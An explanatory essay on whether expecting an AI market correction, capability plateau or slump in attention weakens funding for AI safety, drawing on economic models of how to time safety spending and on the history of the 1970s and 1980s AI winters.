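# Does expecting an AI downturn weaken investment in AI safety?

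## What an AI trough is and what counts as investment in safety

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether through failures in products already in use or through people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. It depends on money, skilled people and regulators' attention, and it has grown alongside an AI boom that many people expect to end. Some expect AI companies' share prices to fall, others expect the technology to improve more slowly, and others expect the public to lose interest. People who think the danger will recede with the boom may see less reason to invest in safety. Whether they do invest less is an empirical question, but answering it first requires specifying which kind of downturn they expect and what counts as investment.

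### Three kinds of trough

A trough is a period of less money, progress or attention after a boom. People use the word for all three, often without saying which they mean.

A market correction is a large fall in the prices of AI companies and in investment in them. Financial journalists also use "correction" for smaller falls, starting at 10% from a recent peak. A capability plateau is a long slowdown in AI progress, during which each new model solves few problems that the last one could not. A slump in attention is a fall in how much the press, the public and politicians care about AI, and it can happen while laboratories and their investors carry on as before.

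One kind of trough can cause another. If new models stopped improving, investors who were counting on improvement would probably sell. Funding also affects capability, because companies have improved their models partly by spending far more on each one. In 2020, the largest training run (the computation that produces a model from data) cost roughly $5 million. That cost grew about 300-fold over the next five years, and another such increase would bring it to around $500 billion in 2030. Few companies, if any, could pay that, so spending would have to grow more slowly, and progress might slow too.

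But share prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to the technology. In early November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index heavy in technology companies, lost 5.5% in a day. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributed the fall to Democratic gains in the US elections, which made investors fear tougher scrutiny of AI and data centres. The episode also complicates the idea that falling markets lead governments to lose interest in AI, since here the prospect of more government interest came before the fall in prices.

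### Gartner's hype cycle

The phrase "trough of disillusionment" comes from Gartner, a US firm that advises companies on technology. Its "hype cycle" is a curve that follows a new technology through five phases. The first is an "innovation trigger", such as an early demonstration, which brings publicity before there is much to buy. At the "peak of inflated expectations", there are a few publicized successes and many failures. In the "trough of disillusionment", interest wanes because trials fail to deliver. Some producers go out of business, and investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early customers. On the "slope of enlightenment", second- and third-generation products appear and more companies pay for trials. Mainstream adoption takes off at the "plateau of productivity". Gartner offers the hype cycle to help executives decide when to buy, and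 only paying clients can see the detailed research.

The hype cycle is a scheme from the consultancy Gartner, and the evidence that technologies follow it is mixed. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found "incongruences". *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) reported that attempts to confirm the cycle by experiment had had little success, although its own publication counts for organic light-emitting diodes, a display technology, fit the curve at least qualitatively. The best evidence for the cycle is Kaivo-Oja's analysis of 151 emerging technologies, cited in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025). Most of those technologies went through all five phases, but generative AI, which produces text, images and computer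 code, was not among the 151. This evidence does not establish the curve as a law, or show that a trough must come or that a recovery must follow.

Generative AI's position on the hype cycle reveals little about what the technology can do. Gartner had already placed it in the trough by August 2025, when BigDATAwire (2025) described many corporate projects as stalling. The causes lay largely with the customers. Only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI, and fewer than half had formal policies for tracking access, usage or accountability. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, describes a study in which media attention to generative AI fluctuated while venture capital investment in it kept growing, the opposite of what the hype cycle predicts. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) wrote that AI investment "remains strong", with uneven returns,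 and that concern about generative AI had moved from the capability of the models to the reliability of applications and the return on investment.

### AI winters

An AI winter is a period of years in which both funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply, as in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. A workable threshold for forecasting one is a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. A year of bad press would not meet this threshold, and neither would a crash in share prices if companies kept building data centres and training models.

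A 50% fall in investment would count as a winter under this test, but if investment had just doubled, the fall would only return it to its level of a year or so before. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives an estimate that AI-related bond issues by hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. If that borrowing halved in 2027, it would still be above its 2025 level. Bonds are only one source of investment, but the same arithmetic applies to any total that has just doubled. Such a fall could still ruin people who had borrowed on the assumption of further growth.

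### AGI and timelines

People who worry about losing control of AI are usually thinking of future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A person's "timelines" are their estimate of when AGI or comparably powerful AI will arrive. A careful estimate is a set of probabilities (say, a 30% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040) rather than a single date.

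Expecting a capability plateau more or less means having long timelines, but an investor can expect a market correction and still believe that AGI is five years away. AI shares may be overpriced even then, because competition may pass the gains on to customers or because debts may fall due before the revenue arrives. A correction would delay AGI to the extent that it left companies unable to pay for larger models. Because training runs are so expensive, some people put a high probability on AGI by about 2030, while spending can still multiply, and spread the rest thinly over the following decades. They take both early AGI and a long slowdown seriously, so they may want safety work that would be useful in either case.

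### Expecting a trough and living through one

In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026). They expected a trough in spending during a year when hyperscalers were not in one and were on course to double their AI borrowing.

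The distinction matters because an actual downturn and the expectation of one would affect safety in different ways. In a market correction, a donor whose fortune is in AI shares has less to give, and a company that has missed its revenue target may dismiss staff, whatever either of them believes about the danger of AI. An expectation alone affects only what people think is worth doing, and it could increase or reduce investment in safety. For example, a donor who expects AI shares to fall has a reason to sell them and give the money away now.

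Most of the historical evidence comes from troughs that had already arrived. It is somewhat relevant to expectations, because someone who foresees a trough partly foresees the lost budgets and changed mood that the evidence records. But it does not separate the effect of having less money from the effect of having changed one's mind, and many of the people it covers had not seen the trough coming. It cannot show how funders behave during a boom they believe is nearly over.

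When people who expect a trough invest little in safety, it is hard to tell whether that expectation is the cause. Some may have thought all along that the danger of AI was exaggerated, and that earlier belief may explain their low investment.

### Money, people and regulatory attention

Safety investment here means the money, skilled people and regulatory attention devoted to preventing harm from AI, including loss of control over it. Philanthropists, companies and governments supply these in different proportions.

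Philanthropists mostly supply money, as grants to independent research groups, universities and training programmes for new researchers. Companies that build AI employ safety teams and pay for the computing power those teams use. Outsiders often have to judge how much a company devotes to safety by the size of its safety team, departures from that team and the company's public commitments. Governments pay for some research and for public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Only governments can supply regulatory attention, meaning legislators' time, the rules they pass and the officials who enforce those rules.

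These forms of investment do not convert easily into one another. A funder cannot use a grant to hire a researcher who has already chosen another field, and a graduate who thinks AI will fizzle out may choose another field even when grants are plentiful. Spending is a poor measure of regulatory attention, because a legislature can pass a strict law at little cost, or fund an institute generously and ignore its findings. The forms can also move in opposite directions in the same year, so a claim that safety investment has risen or fallen is hard to assess unless it specifies the form.

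A trough would also affect some suppliers more than others. Philanthropists are the most vulnerable to a market correction if their donor exposure is high, meaning that their wealth depends heavily on the price of one kind of asset, in this case AI shares. Governments depend much less on those prices and much more on voters' concerns, so a slump in attention would probably weaken regulation first. A company that is short of cash may cut research that earns nothing, while one whose customers are disappointed may spend more on making its products dependable. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their projects with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) by the end of 2027, because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls, and it urges companies to treat governance as a prerequisite for using agents widely. Much of the spending it recommends is on ordinary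 business controls, such as monitoring outputs and capping bills. That spending counts as safety investment only to the extent that it prevents harm, and little of it is aimed at the loss of control that worries many safety researchers.

### Where things stood in December 2026

A correction in share prices had already begun. *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* (Faridi, 2026) reports that by early November the Nasdaq Composite was nearly 12% below its record close of 6 October, and that by the start of December the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, had also entered a correction and lost its gains for the year. On 4 December Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 7.6% while most US shares rose. Investors doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down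 Wall Street* (2026). Many investors feared the other half of a market correction, a large fall in investment itself, but this had not yet happened.

Meanwhile, AI capabilities kept rising fast. In August an unreleased version of Anthropic's AI model Claude improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a particular function, with implications for how prime numbers are distributed. Claude raised the proportion of zeros known to obey the conjecture from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In September Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported an AI solution to one of the six "million-dollar" problems in mathematics, on the equations that govern the motion of fluids. One mathematician compared the feat to IBM's Deep Blue computer beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

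Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, but a proof brings in little revenue. Investors could therefore be right to doubt AI's profits even while the models were getting results that mathematicians had not reached. Still, such results make it hard to read the fall in share prices as a sign that capabilities had plateaued.

### Two rival hypotheses

Hype scepticism is the belief that people overstate AI's present abilities, pace of progress or commercial value. One hypothesis is that it reduces investment in safety, because people who think AI's abilities are exaggerated will tend to think its dangers are too, and will give to other causes, train for other careers or vote for other bills. If AGI then fails to arrive when predicted, those who warned about it lose credibility, and people take the next warning less seriously.

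The rival hypothesis is that hype scepticism can grow together with risk concern, the belief that AI could cause severe harm and that more should be done to prevent it. Doubts about whether AI companies will earn their money back don't settle whether AI can be controlled, and a product that is less reliable than advertised may need more supervision. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats uncertainty about future AI earnings as a source of volatile prices, but also finds that frontier capabilities "have continued to grow" and that recent incidents have illustrated the difficulty of aligning and controlling AI agents. Because a central bank has to monitor many risks at once, its report shows only that the two attitudes can be combined. Which hypothesis is right depends on how many donors, researchers, companies and legislators hold both, and on whether those who do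 still put money or effort into safety.

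## What a rational safety funder would do if a trough were likely

A funder that expects AI to disappoint can spend its safety money now or keep it for later. The two main kinds of trough affect this choice in opposite ways. If capabilities are about to plateau, dangerous systems are probably further away, so the funder has time to wait. Waiting is riskier if share prices are about to crash, because the funder may then have less to give.

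### Two periods and one budget

A small example makes the conflict precise. It is an original illustration rather than a published model, and its numbers are arbitrary. A funder has a budget B and spends x of it now. With probability p, dangerous AI arrives early, and only the money already spent helps. Otherwise AI arrives late. By then the unspent money has grown by a factor of g, and all of it counts. The funder chooses x to maximise

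p·ln(x) + (1 − p)·ln(x + (B − x)g)

The natural logarithms (ln) stand for diminishing returns: each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so the second million does less good than the first. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = pgB / (g − 1)

The funder cannot spend more than B, so it spends everything now if the formula gives more than that. It also spends everything now if g is 1 or less, because waiting then gains nothing.

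Suppose the budget is $100 million and the funder expects its savings to grow by 30%, so g is 1.3. If p is 20%, the funder spends about $87 million now. If it comes to expect a plateau and cuts p to 10%, it spends about $43 million. If it also expects poor markets and lowers g to 1.1, it spends the full $100 million.

| Spending now, out of $100 million | g = 1.1 | g = 1.2 | g = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
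| p = 20% | $100m | $100m | $87m |
| p = 10% | $100m | $60m | $43m |
| p = 5% | $55m | $30m | $22m |

Many people expect both troughs together, since a plateau would probably bring share prices down. For them, the net effect depends on how far p and g fall. A funder who starts at $87 million and halves p will spend less than before if g falls to 1.2, but more if g falls to 1.1.

A funder who spends less now can end up giving more in total. In the $43 million case, the funder holds back $57 million, which grows to about $74 million. If AI arrives late, safety work eventually receives $117 million, compared with $104 million when p is 20%. Someone who saw only this year's grants could easily mistake the delay for a loss of interest.

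Most investors see a crash as possible but not certain, and even that possibility is a reason to spend more now. Suppose p is 10% and the savings will either grow by 80% or shrink by 20%, with equal chances. The average growth is still 30%, but the funder now spends about $58 million instead of $43 million, because the bad outcome hurts more than the good one helps. Selling the risky shares would remove most of this reason to spend early, so the case for doing so is strongest for donors who cannot easily sell. This matters in AI safety because some of the largest donors made their fortunes in technology companies.

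### What the example leaves out

In the example, a dollar is equally useful whenever the funder spends it. But training a researcher takes years, so a funder who waits for clear danger may find nobody to hire. That is a reason to pay for training early, even when p is low.

Other research is only possible on later systems. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that research on the wrong kind of AI model may not apply to the dangerous kind. In the example, this raises g. If a dollar will buy twice as much useful research later, savings that grow by 30% give a g of 2.6, and with p at 10% the funder spends only $16 million now. Even if a crash cuts the fund's value by a quarter, buying twice as much research per dollar still gives a g of 1.5, and the funder would hold back $70 million.

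Deferred money may also never reach safety work if the donor dies, changes their mind or finds another cause. The formula can include this risk in p, since money that never arrives is as useless as money that arrives too late. With p at 10%, a further 10% chance of losing the savings raises the effective p to 19% and the amount to spend now from $43 million to $82 million. A trough makes such losses more likely, because a donor who saved for a problem they considered urgent may stop seeing it that way. So a funder who expects a plateau has reason to commit its savings to safety in advance.

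### Which work can wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the best time to work on existential risk depends on the type of work. Specific research done decades ahead may address the wrong risk, because people see distant dangers poorly (Ord calls this "nearsightedness"), or it may duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thought such research could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. The benefits of recruiting people and setting priorities build up over time, so Ord thought this work could be worth ten times as much if done early. Research that requires a long series of steps also needs an early start, though Ord was least sure how much this matters.

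Ord's advice was to build the field first and leave most of the specific research for later decades. That advice depended on timelines that were long by today's standards. A survey of experts had put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. A funder who now expects a long plateau is in a similar position and, if Ord was right, should move money from technical projects into training and recruitment rather than withdraw it. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people working on the problem should plan their efforts together as a portfolio.

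The main argument against waiting is that few people will have worked on the early scenario if it happens. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The model assumes that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it, so an extra unit of work is worth less the more work the problem will receive in total. The value of work on the early scenario, relative to the late one, is then the product of these ratios:

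- how likely the early scenario is, compared with the late one (median guess 0.22);
- how well today's researchers can target the early problem, compared with the late one (1.5);
- how much total work the late problem will receive, compared with the early one (10).

The product is 3.3, so work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable as work on the late one, even though the early scenario is much less likely. On these figures, work on the late scenario would become the better choice only if the expectation of a plateau pushed the first ratio below about 0.07. If other funders leave because they expect a plateau, the early problem will receive even less work, which makes each remaining dollar more valuable.

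The result depends on the assumption that today's work does not affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that each field grows exponentially from the work that already exists. Work on the late scenario is then about one and a half times as valuable. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford supplied five to eight guesses for each ratio used as an input, and swapping one person's guesses for another's could reverse the conclusion. Cotton-Barratt also warned that if the field prepared too visibly for early AI and it did not arrive on schedule, the field would look silly and might struggle to get attention for the likelier late scenario.

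### How fast to spend a fund

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) replaced the two periods with a continuous schedule. In its model, a single funder controls all the philanthropic money committed to AI risk. The funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. As preparedness increases, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The user enters a probability distribution for AGI's arrival date, and a program searches for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of a good outcome.

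In most scenarios, the best schedule spent between 5% and 35% of capital a year during the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3%. Longer timelines lowered the best rate, as in the two-period example. If making AI safe was moderately difficult, the best rate was about 30% a year for a median arrival date of 2030, about 12% for 2040 and about 10% for 2050. Even with a 20-year delay, then, the best rate was more than three times the actual one. In another model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors also get some benefit from money left over after AGI, but shorter timelines still favour faster spending.

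Cook and Corlouer found that slower growth in the funder's wealth lowers the best spending rate, whereas in the two-period example it raises it. They assumed that capital would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%, and then tried lower growth. A funder with a tenth of the starting capital also spent at a lower rate, because it did better to save until it could afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve. Slow growth probably has a similar effect, since it makes a funder poorer in the long run. The two-period example has no such reason to save, because the first dollar does the most good.

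Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether small safety efforts achieve much on their own, and nobody has measured that. But the lowest growth rate that Cook and Corlouer tried was 5%, so their result does not apply to a funder who expects to lose money. For such a funder, saving up makes little sense unless research is about to become much more productive. A loss of this kind came only weeks later, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Cook and Corlouer's growth estimate had included $17 billion of his money.

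The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who supplied the estimates, reported having spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". One input that matters a good deal for a plateau is how much current research on large language models will still be useful if AGI does not arrive until 2050, which is put at perhaps only 1% to 30%. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* objected that the schedules reach their highest spending after the single most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer explained that the funder's money grows faster than the chance of AGI declines, so the result again depends heavily on the growth assumption.

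In Cook and Corlouer's model, expecting an unmistakable sign that AGI is close is not a reason to hold back spending until it comes. They tested a version in which the funder gets such a warning and can spend 10% of its money in the last six months. The warning improved the outcome by 36%, but it also raised the best rate of spending before it came.

### How much a society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asked how much of its income a whole society should spend on reducing this risk. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction at the end of a fixed period. They increase safety spending until another dollar of it is worth no more to them than a dollar of consumption.

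Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, even if people care nothing for future generations. Jones also drew the inputs at random ten million times. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs, but it was zero in a third of them.

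A plateau is a reason to spread safety spending over more years. Moving the danger from 5 years away to 20 lowers the best spending rate only from 16.9% of GDP a year to 10.2%. Because the spending then lasts four times as long, the total rises from about 85% of one year's GDP to about two years' worth.

Doubting the danger itself has a much larger effect. Halving the risk to 0.5% nearly halves the best rate, to 8.3%, and at a risk of 0.1% people should spend nothing. In this model, a hype sceptic who thinks AGI will be dangerous but late should therefore favour a long programme of safety work, while one who thinks AI will never be very dangerous may favour none.

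The large figures come mainly from the high value of life. The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones assumed rather than estimated from data. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best amount to spend would again be zero. The model is of little use for studying market corrections, because people in it pay for safety out of current income and have no investments to lose.

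### Safety research during rapid progress

Two models by the economist Li Gan cover a much shorter period, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. Safety work then depends on access to computing power (compute) as well as on money. Both models take their main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In each, full-speed development from that starting point to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability that humans lose control.

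In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) starts with a laboratory that gives 50% of its compute to research on capabilities, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. A regulator wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but limits how much service customers lose and how late any new capability may arrive. If the extra safety compute comes only from customers, the best rule Gan found gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start, then lowers its share in steps to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. A constant safety share that takes the same amount of service from customers cuts it only to 58%. If the probability at full speed is 25%, giving safety more compute early cuts it to 14%.

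Early safety work does more good because it makes every later system less dangerous. Customers also lose less, because the models they give up are weaker and the laboratory has less compute. Gan attributes this result to the assumptions that customers' losses count equally at every date, that the danger ends when development is complete, and that safety progress depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. In some other models, people care less about extra consumption as they grow richer, and society shifts resources towards safety over time. The case for starting early can also fail if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves, but in Gan's calibration its productivity would have to more than triple.

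Gan also argues that who should give up compute depends on whether customers could use all the compute that capability research frees up when development is complete. If they could, they would lose a lot from a delay in completion, and would lose less by giving up compute now. If they could not, capability research should give up some of its share too. A slump in demand for AI would resemble the second case, so less might be lost by slowing down.

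In the second model, the regulator does not know how productive safety research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. To meet the cap, safety research must reduce the danger from the final system by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. If the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes at least 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central assumption, no policy can keep both promises.

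One simple policy comes close to this limit. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The policy assumes that compute doubles every six months, so that after a year the laboratory has four times as much. It can then repeat the original development with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and use the rest for safety. If a market correction stopped compute from growing during that year, development would still need 50%, leaving only half for safety.

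### The asymmetry argument

Many people who support safety spending despite a likely plateau make a simpler argument, that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If dangerous AI arrives early and nobody has prepared, the harm could be enormous and permanent. If it arrives late, some of the early spending was premature, but the trained people and the institutions are still there. On this view, a funder should prepare for early AI even if it will probably come late.

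Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, roughly estimated this asymmetry. A funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines, and then learns they are short, can improve its expected results by 40% if it changes its spending schedule. A funder who makes the opposite mistake and corrects it gains 20%. These figures depend on the same hurried guesses as Cook's earlier work with Corlouer, but they suggest that wrongly expecting a longer wait is the worse mistake.

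In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) object that the argument can justify almost any level of spending, because its supporters can defend each extra dollar by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Overpreparation also has drawbacks that are hard to see. It uses money that could have gone to problems that already exist, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals.

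*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that common calculations also exaggerate the stakes. One mistake is to ignore background risk. If other dangers are likely to destroy humanity anyway, preventing one catastrophe adds fewer years to humanity's future than those calculations assume. This criticism applies most strongly to arguments that count vast numbers of future people. It applies less to Jones's baseline, which counts only people alive today.

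Given the objection, the asymmetry argument is still a reason to spend something, but it doesn't settle how much. That also depends on how likely early AI is and how much an extra dollar would reduce the danger, and these limit how much is worth spending. In the two-period example, leaving nothing for the early scenario counts as infinitely bad, yet with p at 1% and g at 1.3 the funder spends only about $4 million of its $100 million now. Jones's model also weighs an enormous loss against a modest cost, and the best amount to spend is still zero in a third of the runs.

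Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be useful whenever AGI arrived, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems and the means to track their progress. This helps a funder choose between projects, but not decide how much to spend overall. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* they concentrated on safeguards that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. They accepted that these would have "rough edges", because approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. A funder confident of a long plateau would have more reason to fund the slower, more theoretical work.

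## The AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s

The AI winters show how funders responded when AI disappointed, which a model of what they should do cannot. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Grunewald, 2023) gives the usual dates of the two winters as 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. Governments supplied much of the money for AI, and nearly all of the money went toward making AI work. Almost nobody was funding safety, so the winters are good evidence about how funders treat a disappointing technology but much weaker evidence about safety.

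### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The earliest large funding cut came before either winter, in machine translation. For about a decade, the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded research on computer translation, mainly from Russian. In April 1964, the agencies' joint group on language processing appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the work. The committee's 1966 report, *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, put government spending at some $20 million over ten years. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) thinks the US spent closer to $12–13 million on translation research. The larger figure included conferences, the committee's own costs, some barely related linguistics and probably much computer equipment.

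The committee found that the money had produced little. One member, the psychologist John Carroll, ran an evaluation in which people could understand most of an unedited machine translation but read it slowly and were sometimes misled. The committee calculated that if readers took twice as long over a machine translation as over a good human one, a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The government also had no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 on contract and used about 300 in an average month.

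Besides describing these past disappointments, the committee forecast that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It expected a capability plateau, and the US government withheld substantial funding for about 20 years. This is the closest case from the period to a funder cutting money because of what it expected. But the forecast was based on the field's poor record, and some of the decline began before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Other projects continued after the report, and the one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975.

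The committee still recommended money for computational linguistics (the study of language with computers), tools to help human translators and better ways to evaluate translations. So its low expectations of the technology came with more interest in testing it, although the tests concerned quality and cost rather than harm.

### Lighthill and British funding

In Britain the trouble centred on the University of Edinburgh, where the Science Research Council, which funded university science, had helped pay for a department of machine intelligence in the 1960s. By the early 1970s the council worried that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), and it asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent survey. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given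 Lighthill a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, saying that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing its money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory.

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI and replies from other scientists. He divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, mainly building robots. The first two had produced some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped for, and the work on robots had discouraged almost everyone. Lighthill's main technical explanation for the disappointing results was the combinatorial explosion. As a program is given more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows so fast that a method that solves a toy problem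 fails on a realistic one.

Most of this concerned the previous 25 years. Lighthill also looked ahead, because respected scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He answered that one should check how earlier predictions had turned out. This reasoning resembles the false-alarm effect, in which people stop trusting warnings after earlier ones seem not to come true, but Lighthill's correspondents seem to have been expressing a hope rather than a warning.

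A later overview of the Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. Lighthill, however, maintained in 1982 that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after the reorganisation, with Michie on the sidelines. Large-scale funding returned with the Alvey programme. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) puts the programme's funding at $500 million and connects it to an international race set off by fear of Japan. The council had acted on results it already found disappointing, and it helped to cause the downturn more than it foresaw it.

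### The DARPA cuts

The US defence research agency DARPA (called ARPA until the early 1970s) paid for most American AI research. It began to change direction because of a law unrelated to AI's results. Congress, worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, passed the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which limited the Defense Department to research of direct use to the armed forces. Haigh dates the explicit restriction on ARPA to 1973. Under the restriction, managers had to justify AI by its immediate military value, and Lighthill's criticisms gave them another reason to question the research.

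The cut to speech recognition research is the best documented. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years in 1971, with a further five years to follow. The advisers set a target of recognising 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon University's system, Harpy, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test it. Some of the agency's managers judged the programme a failure, and DARPA dropped the second five years.

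Accounts differ on how deep the wider cuts went. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec recalled that DARPA cut contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing because it wanted to teach a lesson to people who had promised too much. But the National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much". Those universities had to write more reports and show more tangible results, and laboratories that depended on robotics lost more funding.

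Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership in the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 in 1973, when Lighthill's survey came out, to 3,500 by mid-1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print. On this evidence, some prominent laboratories lost funding in the 1970s, but attention to AI did not fall. Researchers from those laboratories later wrote many of the field's memoirs, which may be why the episode is so well remembered.

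### The 1984 warning and the collapse after 1987

By 1984 AI was attracting large investments again. Japan had announced a national computing project, the Fifth Generation, and in 1983 DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and faster computers. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker DEC estimated that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year.

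That year the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the discussion in full. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because its autonomous vehicles did not work, the Japanese government would give up, every start-up would fail and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some people already called this the "AI Winter". McDermott did not think it likely, "nor even a milder version of it", but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

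The other speakers disagreed about the danger. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most pessimistic. He warned that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read one book, and that when those groups failed, the companies' presidents would complain to senior defence officials. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but thought government money would last. B. Chandrasekaran predicted an "AI dusk". John McDermott, who had built one of DEC's systems, questioned whether disappointment would end funding, since a customer who expected too much would learn what the technology could do and might keep paying for it.

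Much of the worst case came true. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and its leaders then quietly shifted the focus of computing research from AI to high-performance computing. Companies found that software meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems, which few other firms could afford. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language AI researchers preferred, collapsed when ordinary workstations from Sun and others improved. Some of the business survived, and North American sales of expert systems were still around $250 million a year in the late 1990s.

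Few people seem to have changed course because of the warning. US federal spending on AI more than doubled in the four years after the panel, according to the figures that the National Research Council reproduces:

| US federal funding for AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, including Strategic Computing | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Basic research only | 44 | 63 | 82 | 86 | 86 |

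Ohlander had doubted that anyone could do much to soften a downturn, saying, "We're pretty much riding the whirlwind." A man in the audience from a large company said his group was already dropping the terms "AI" and "expert systems" to keep expectations down. The boom was drawing young researchers into start-ups, and Schank, who had founded one himself, urged them to stay in science.

The panel is the clearest case of people discussing a winter before it came, but it is a poor test of the effects of expecting one. Most of the speakers thought a severe winter unlikely, so they had little reason to prepare. The rising budgets show that a public warning did not lead the government to make early cuts, but not what officials would have done had they believed it.

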